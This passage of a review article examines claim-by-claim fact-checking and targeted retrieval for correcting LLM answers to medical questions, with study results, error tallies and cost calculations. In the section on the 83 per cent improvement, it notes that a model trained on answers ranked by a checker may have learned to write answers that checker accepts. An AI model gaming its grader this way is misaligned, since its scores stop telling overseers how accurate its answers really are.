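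GPT-4.1, used as an automatic grader, scored the same GPT-4o answers at 66 out of 100 for correctness both before and after correction, while the human rater judged ten better and four worse. Changing one claim in seven may matter to a doctor without affecting a general score. The rater may also have given credit for very small changes.

### AMEGA and Self-Refine

To cover more models, Vladika and colleagues used AMEGA, an automated test of how well answers follow medical guidelines. It has 20 patient cases with 135 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers against 1,337 criteria, with a maximum score of 50. Correction raised the scores of all 16 models by more than chance would explain.

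Smaller models tended to gain more. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its gain was −0.754, but the reported p-value suggests that this was calculated from only eight models. If so, a single model can strongly affect the result, such as Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest in the table below, which gained 4.4 points.

They also compared the system with *Self-Refine* (2023), in which a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it. The method needs no extra training or further search. It therefore comes close to a second attempt without new documents, a control that the LEAF study lacks.

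| Model | First answer | After claim checking | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.1 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Claim checking runs a search for every claim, while Self-Refine asks the model to criticise its own answer. Claim checking did significantly better with MedGemma and Llama, and significantly worse with GPT-4o. The two methods were about equal with the Gemini models, the most recent in the comparison.

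Even with small models, the advantage of claim checking may come from dividing the work into short tasks rather than from the search. In their preprint, Vladika and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with one long feedback prompt but handle many short tasks well.

AMEGA also seems to measure something besides medical ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Vladika and colleagues think their prompts, written for GPT models, may have held the Gemini models back. A grader that awards points for each criterion may also favour broader answers. Self-Refine can add new material to an answer, while a system that corrects only false claims has little opportunity to do so.

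### When people checked every flag

The Munich raters found few false alarms on three of the four sets, but a closely related study found many more. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used 160 questions on four European heart guidelines, 100 of them based on real patients. GPT-5.4 drafted each answer without retrieval. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, then checked each claim against five passages retrieved for it.

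A claim failed only if a passage contradicted it, so missing evidence did not trigger a correction. When a claim failed, GPT-5.4 received it with the checker's reason and rewrote the answer. Four ways of searching, with three runs of each, produced 1,920 final answers.

The checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts, and Masimov and colleagues examined all of them:

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
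|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Consistent with another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the flags were therefore right, even though the checker had to find a contradiction before raising one. The true share may be somewhat higher. A clinician reviewed every claim that the first examination had classified as a real error and reclassified some of them. This review could only reduce the number of real errors, because the clinician didn't review the claims classified as consistent with the guideline. GPT-5.4, acting as a second checker, agreed with the original flag for 113 of those 235 claims.

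Many of the 606 flags concerned the same claim in different runs. After merging them, Masimov and colleagues had 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. Correction fixed 38 of the 59 errors, but it also turned 15 of the 75 correct claims into false ones and weakened another 17. These numbers suggest roughly what happens when a system tells the model which claims failed: the model usually fixes real errors, but it sometimes damages correct claims that were wrongly rejected.

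Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 per cent, contained genuine errors. This counts only errors in claims that the checker still rejected at the end. To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, the clinician read 100 of them without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. One claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2 per cent of accepted claims were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 6.7 per cent.

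At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 450 undetected errors, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. If the undetected errors were spread evenly, roughly one answer in five would contain at least one, although the margin of error allows anything from one in 20 to two in five. On the estimate of 450, the checker found about 39 per cent of all errors, not far from the 46 to 52 per cent it found on the Munich sets that were not used for tuning.

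Restricting each claim's search to the guideline section that the question came from improved the results modestly. The share of correct flags rose from 47 to 51 per cent, and the number of distinct errors found rose from 42 to 47. A claim taken out of its answer can match a recommendation for a different group of patients, and information from the question helps to rule that out. To do this, an operator would need to know the right section in advance, as the researchers did.

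### What an ordinary search delivers

The Munich system starts with question-driven retrieval, which Kim and colleagues examined in a study first released in November 2025. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions, once with retrieved passages and once without. Half of the questions came from patients and half resembled those of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made about 80,500 judgements on the 800 answers.

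For each question, the study used a list of statements that an adequate answer must include, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one. Only 22 per cent of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, and nearly a third of the questions had no relevant passage at all. The share of relevant passages was 15 per cent for exam-style questions, which implies about 28 per cent for questions from patients. This difference fits the idea that patient vignettes make poor search queries.

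Retrieval can also fail when a question names its subject. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used some of this material in its answer.

The models also selected passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 49 per cent of the relevant ones and Llama about 28 per cent, and more than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used this dose but didn't examine its safety. The citation makes the claim look well supported, and a reader would have to open the study to see that it isn't.

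With retrieval, both models' answers became less factual and less complete. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a false statement fell by up to 6 per cent, and Llama covered over 5 per cent less of the required content. Llama's statements were true more than 8 per cent less often when they cited an irrelevant passage than when they cited a relevant one. This doesn't prove that the irrelevant passages caused the errors, since questions with no relevant passages may be harder to answer.

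These ratings are more reliable than the Munich ones because the raters didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. Kim and colleagues also removed the reference lists, which might have revealed this. Still, the raters agreed much more on whether a passage supported a statement than on whether a statement was true. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.76 for support and 0.51 for truth. Even doctors often disagree about what counts as an error, which limits how precisely any study of this kind can measure errors.

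### What filtering and a new query changed

Kim and colleagues designed their passage filter and their search with the model's draft answer to fix these two problems. Testing each change separately shows how much it contributed to average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests:

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Search with the question | 56.0% | 66.7% |
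| Search with the question, plus filter | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| Search with the draft | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Search with the draft, plus filter | 60.5% | 68.6% |

Changing only the query added 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, more than the filter added for either. The advantage of searching with a draft therefore doesn't depend on the filter.

Experts then read the smaller model's answers to 45 published clinical cases, with these results:

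| Measure | No retrieval | Search with the question | Search with the draft, plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option chosen | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Statements that were true | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Required content covered | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |

With so few cases, the differences between the two kinds of search could be due to chance. But the table shows that answers can have flaws that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure. Searching with the question increased the number of correct choices but slightly lowered the share of true statements. The best version chose the correct option in 71 per cent of cases, yet its answers covered less than half of what an adequate explanation needed.

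In the 27 cases where experts also judged the evidence, the share of relevant passages among the first eight rose from 42 to 54 per cent. But more than a third of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant, and the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six.

In a final test, two dermatology residents compared lists of possible diagnoses for 40 real patients without knowing how the system had produced each list. A suitable diagnosis appeared among the first three in 72.5 per cent of cases without retrieval, 75 per cent with the ordinary search and 85 per cent with the improved one. All three versions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases.

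## Reports from use, and what the method costs

An organisation that wants to use targeted retrieval on its own documents usually lacks the answer keys and large published literature that exam questions come with. Tran and colleagues tried LEAF on 208 private medical documents and describe the trial as a real-world deployment, but they report no users and no clinicians' ratings. They also didn't compare Fact-Check-then-RAG with an ordinary search on these documents, so the trial is mainly informative about the retriever.

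### When the retriever confuses similar documents

ColBERT had worked well on the exam questions but struggled with the private documents, which share much of their terminology. Tran and colleagues replaced it with a hybrid search that combines keyword matching with learned similarity. They then had the checker score correct and incorrect answers that they had constructed from the documents:

| Retriever | Score for correct answers | Score for incorrect answers | F1 |
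|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | 0.627 | 0.378 | 0.63 |
| Hybrid search | 0.852 | 0.218 | 0.83 |

The F1 appears to measure the checker's verdicts, not the search results. With ColBERT, on average more than a third of the statements in correct answers failed, and an answer needs a score of 1 to pass.

A weak retriever also makes the repair worse, because the new prompt reuses the passages the checker used. Suppose a company has manuals for two similar scanners with different dose limits. If a draft gives the right limit for the first scanner but the search finds the second manual, the checker rejects a true claim. The model then receives the wrong manual and may change the limit to match it. If the draft had wrongly given the second scanner's limit, the same search would have led the checker to accept the error, and no repair would have followed.

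The same problem occurs in chemistry. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared a live search for each substance with supplying the right reference data. The live search did just as well for molecular formulas, but for rarer crystals it recovered almost none of the benefit. It covered only about a fifth of those crystals and tended to return a compound's most stable crystal form instead of the one named in the question.

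### Where the 83 per cent improvement came from

The LEAF abstract advertises an 83 per cent improvement in factuality scores in this trial, from 0.438 to 0.803. The improvement came from further training, not from retrieval after a failed check:

| Model | Checker's score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, unchanged | 0.438 |
| After training on the private documents and on example answers | 0.754 |
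| After further training on answers ranked by the checker | 0.803 |

In the last step, the model wrote ten answers to each of 1,320 questions. Answers that scored 1 became examples to prefer, and those below 0.7 became examples to avoid. The checker that scored these answers also graded the final model, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that this checker accepts. But about 87 per cent of the gain came before the checker had selected any training data. The evaluation used 100 questions, and nobody confirmed the scores by hand or against an answer key.

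The exam tests give better evidence that the checker can select useful training data, because they were scored against answer keys. Training Llama 3 8B on its own answers that passed the check raised its average accuracy from 62.7 to 67.5 per cent, while training it on answers selected by the older Factcheck-GPT raised it only to 64.6. But Tran and colleagues don't describe using separate questions for training and testing, so the model may have been trained on its own answers to the test questions, though not on the answer keys.

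Picking the highest-scoring of five drafts did about as well, at 68.0 per cent, without any training or regeneration. That method requires five checks on every question, whereas with training the checks are done only once.

### Claim checking in organisations

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses claim checking for summaries of patient records, according to a 2025 VentureBeat article. Its system splits each summary into facts and matches them to the original laboratory results or imaging reports. A second model then scores how well each fact agrees with its source. Early versions of the summaries contained errors such as the wrong age for a patient.

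The article credits the method with removing nearly all retrieval-related errors in non-diagnostic work, but gives no error rates and relies on an interview with one of the clinic's medical directors. It doesn't describe what happens to a fact that fails the check, so there is no evidence that the system searches again or regenerates the summary. The task is also easier than answering a medical question, because every correct fact should already be in the patient's record.

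*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) describes a checker that compares answers with their sources inside a production retrieval system. It reads documents of up to 32,000 tokens, because checkers limited to short extracts often missed evidence elsewhere in the document. Large models can read that much text but are too slow for an interactive service, so the checker varies how much processing it does to fit the time available. The paper doesn't present the checker as a way to trigger new searches.

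The closest measurement comes from the computing centre of the United Nations University. Chong's *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four additions to a retrieval system in every combination, using 24 questions about regulations and manuals. In one addition, a small model lists what the question asks for and checks the draft for each item. The system searches again and writes a new answer if an item is missing, rather than if a claim is unsupported.

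This check raised the average quality score from 3.60 to 4.31 out of 5, and the average time from 78 to 169 seconds. Splitting the question into several searches before writing scored only 3.79 and took 115 seconds. Two human raters graded a sample more strictly than the AI judge did, but the check still improved scores when two other AI models regraded all the answers. As in the LEAF tests, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new search and how much from the second attempt.

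No deployment from 2025 or 2026 in medicine, law or finance seems to have published a measurement of retrieval after a failed claim.

### How many calls one answer takes

Tran and colleagues report an average of 3 model calls and 1,050.8 generated tokens per MedQA question for Fact-Check-then-RAG, against 1 call and 467.0 tokens for question-driven retrieval. Their own procedure implies many more calls. For a draft of five statements that fails the check, the count is:

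| Step | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Write the draft | 1 | 0 |
| Write and run three queries per statement | 15 | 15 |
| Rate each statement | 5 | 0 |
| Write the new answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 15 |

Splitting the draft into statements may take one more call. Each extra statement in a longer draft adds four calls and three searches. One of the hip-pain drafts scored 0.64, which is possible only with 11 or more statements, so checking it took at least 44 calls and 33 searches.

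The reported 3 calls may count the draft, the check and the new answer as one call each. The token figure also seems too low to include the whole check. If a draft is about as long as an answer from question-driven retrieval, and 36 per cent of drafts are regenerated, writing the answers takes about 635 tokens per question. That leaves about 416 tokens for 15 queries and five ratings. The rating printed for the hip-pain case has more than 60 words, so five ratings of that length would use up the remaining tokens and leave none for the queries.

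A count of generated tokens also omits the text the checker reads. For each statement, the checker writes its three queries after reading zero, three and six passages, and rates the statement after reading nine. For five statements, it therefore reads 90 passages, counting repeats, and operators usually pay for input as well as output.

Running the checks in parallel cut the checking time per answer from 20 seconds to 3 or 4 but didn't reduce the computation. The three queries for one statement still have to run in sequence. Mishra and colleagues estimate that checking a draft roughly doubles the time to an answer, since the check can't start until the draft is complete.

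Shorter verdicts would make checking faster. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that runs seven or eight checks in parallel in about a quarter of a second, because the model produces a single token for each. RAFE, by contrast, generates an explanation before every verdict. An operator could have it output only the label, but would first need to test whether this makes it less accurate.

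### The cost of other methods

Li and Flanigan compared the time and tokens that several correction methods use on biographies. The table below gives both as multiples of what question-driven retrieval uses for one answer. The search counts assume a five-sentence answer and, for RARR, three questions per sentence. The search count for Fact-Check-then-RAG comes from its published procedure.

| Method | Searches | Time | Tokens |
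|---|---|---|---|
| Question-driven retrieval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAC | 1 | 3.9 | 3 |
| CRITIC | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| RARR | 15 | 70 | 21 |
| EVER | 15 | 150 | 13 |
| Fact-Check-then-RAG | 15 | Not measured | Not measured |

RAC saves time by reusing the documents from its one search. Li and Flanigan say it is up to 40 times faster than earlier methods and uses up to seven times fewer tokens. The 40-fold figure comes from comparing RAC with EVER's usual sentence-by-sentence checking. When EVER instead checked the sentences after finishing the whole draft, using the same documents as RAC, it took 98 times as long as an uncorrected answer, or about 25 times as long as RAC. RAC was only two to three times faster than CRITIC.

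EVER, the slowest method, was also the most accurate in one of the biography tests, beating RAC by 3.6 points. Whether that gain justifies a wait many times longer depends on the use. Li and Flanigan found EVER too expensive to run on LongFact with GPT-4o.

Search agents also use more tokens and time than a fixed sequence of steps. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared an agent that decides when to search with a system that always rewrites the question and reranks the results. On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. The difference from the simplest form of RAG would presumably be larger, since the fixed system spent nearly half its time rewriting questions.

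The extra searches did little for the agent. It searched again in about 10 per cent of cases, and 53 per cent of the documents it then found were the same as before. Its ranking score was 43.9, compared with 49.5 for the fixed system with rewriting and reranking. No unsupported claim triggered these searches, so the agent had no specific missing evidence to look for. The result gives reason to doubt that repeated searching is worthwhile by itself, but it doesn't test targeted retrieval.

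### Cheaper checks

A check takes much less computation when a program can do it. Polat and colleagues use a program to extract chemical formulas and other values from a model's answer and compare them with databases. If a value is wrong, the model receives the correct one and revises its answer. This cut the share of wrong formulas from 22 to 4 per cent, with 3.2 times fewer retrievals than supplying reference data for every question. It required about 1.75 times as many model calls as answering without a check. The retrieval count seems to leave out the database lookups made during the check, but these take little computation.

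Nearly all of the improvement came from two open models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46 to 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 10 to 8 per cent, which could be chance. GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to correct.

Checking every claim can also waste effort. On 52 tasks where the final answer depended on a formula or a similar fact, correcting the facts didn't improve the answers. Polat and colleagues examined 205 flags and found that 203 concerned details that didn't affect the answer. When they extended the check to the calculated result, accuracy rose from 83 to 90 per cent. Limiting RAFE to the statements that support the conclusion might likewise avoid many calls.

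### When the cost is worth paying

Polat and colleagues give a formula for the reduction in the error rate:

reduction = e × d × r − (1 − e) × f × b

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong before the check, d is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, and r is the share of flagged wrong answers that the system repairs. In the second part, f is the share of correct answers that the checker flags by mistake, and b is the share of those that the system replaces with a wrong answer.

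Dividing the extra cost per question by this reduction gives the cost of removing one error. The next table uses RAFE's approximate rates on MedQA, where it flagged 67 per cent of wrong answers and 25 per cent of correct ones. The table also uses invented figures, which assume that the system corrects half of the flagged errors, makes 5 per cent of the flagged correct answers wrong, and costs an extra 5 cents per question.

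| Wrong answers before the check | Net errors removed per 100 answers | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2 | $0.54 |
| 10% | 2.2 | $2.25 |
| 5% | 0.5 | $10.26 |
| 2% | −0.6 | None removed |

At these rates, the method increases the total number of errors if fewer than about 3.6 per cent of answers are wrong to begin with. Above that level, it may be worth spending ten dollars to prevent a wrong drug dose, but not to prevent a wrong answer to a trivia question.

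Fact-Check-then-RAG should also be compared with the alternative that requires the least computation. On PubMedQA, question-driven retrieval achieved most of Fact-Check-then-RAG's gain with a single search. If the average draft has five statements, each additional correct answer from Fact-Check-then-RAG required more than 700 extra model calls. On MedQA, question-driven retrieval lowered accuracy, so the better comparison is with no retrieval, and each additional correct answer required about 500 calls.

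The method can be too slow even when its price is acceptable. A doctor looking up a treatment may tolerate three or four extra seconds, but that delay would be too long in a spoken conversation. Written work such as discharge summaries and legal memos seems the most promising use, if the first draft still contains enough errors for the checker to find. Readers can wait several minutes for these documents, and errors in them may have serious consequences.
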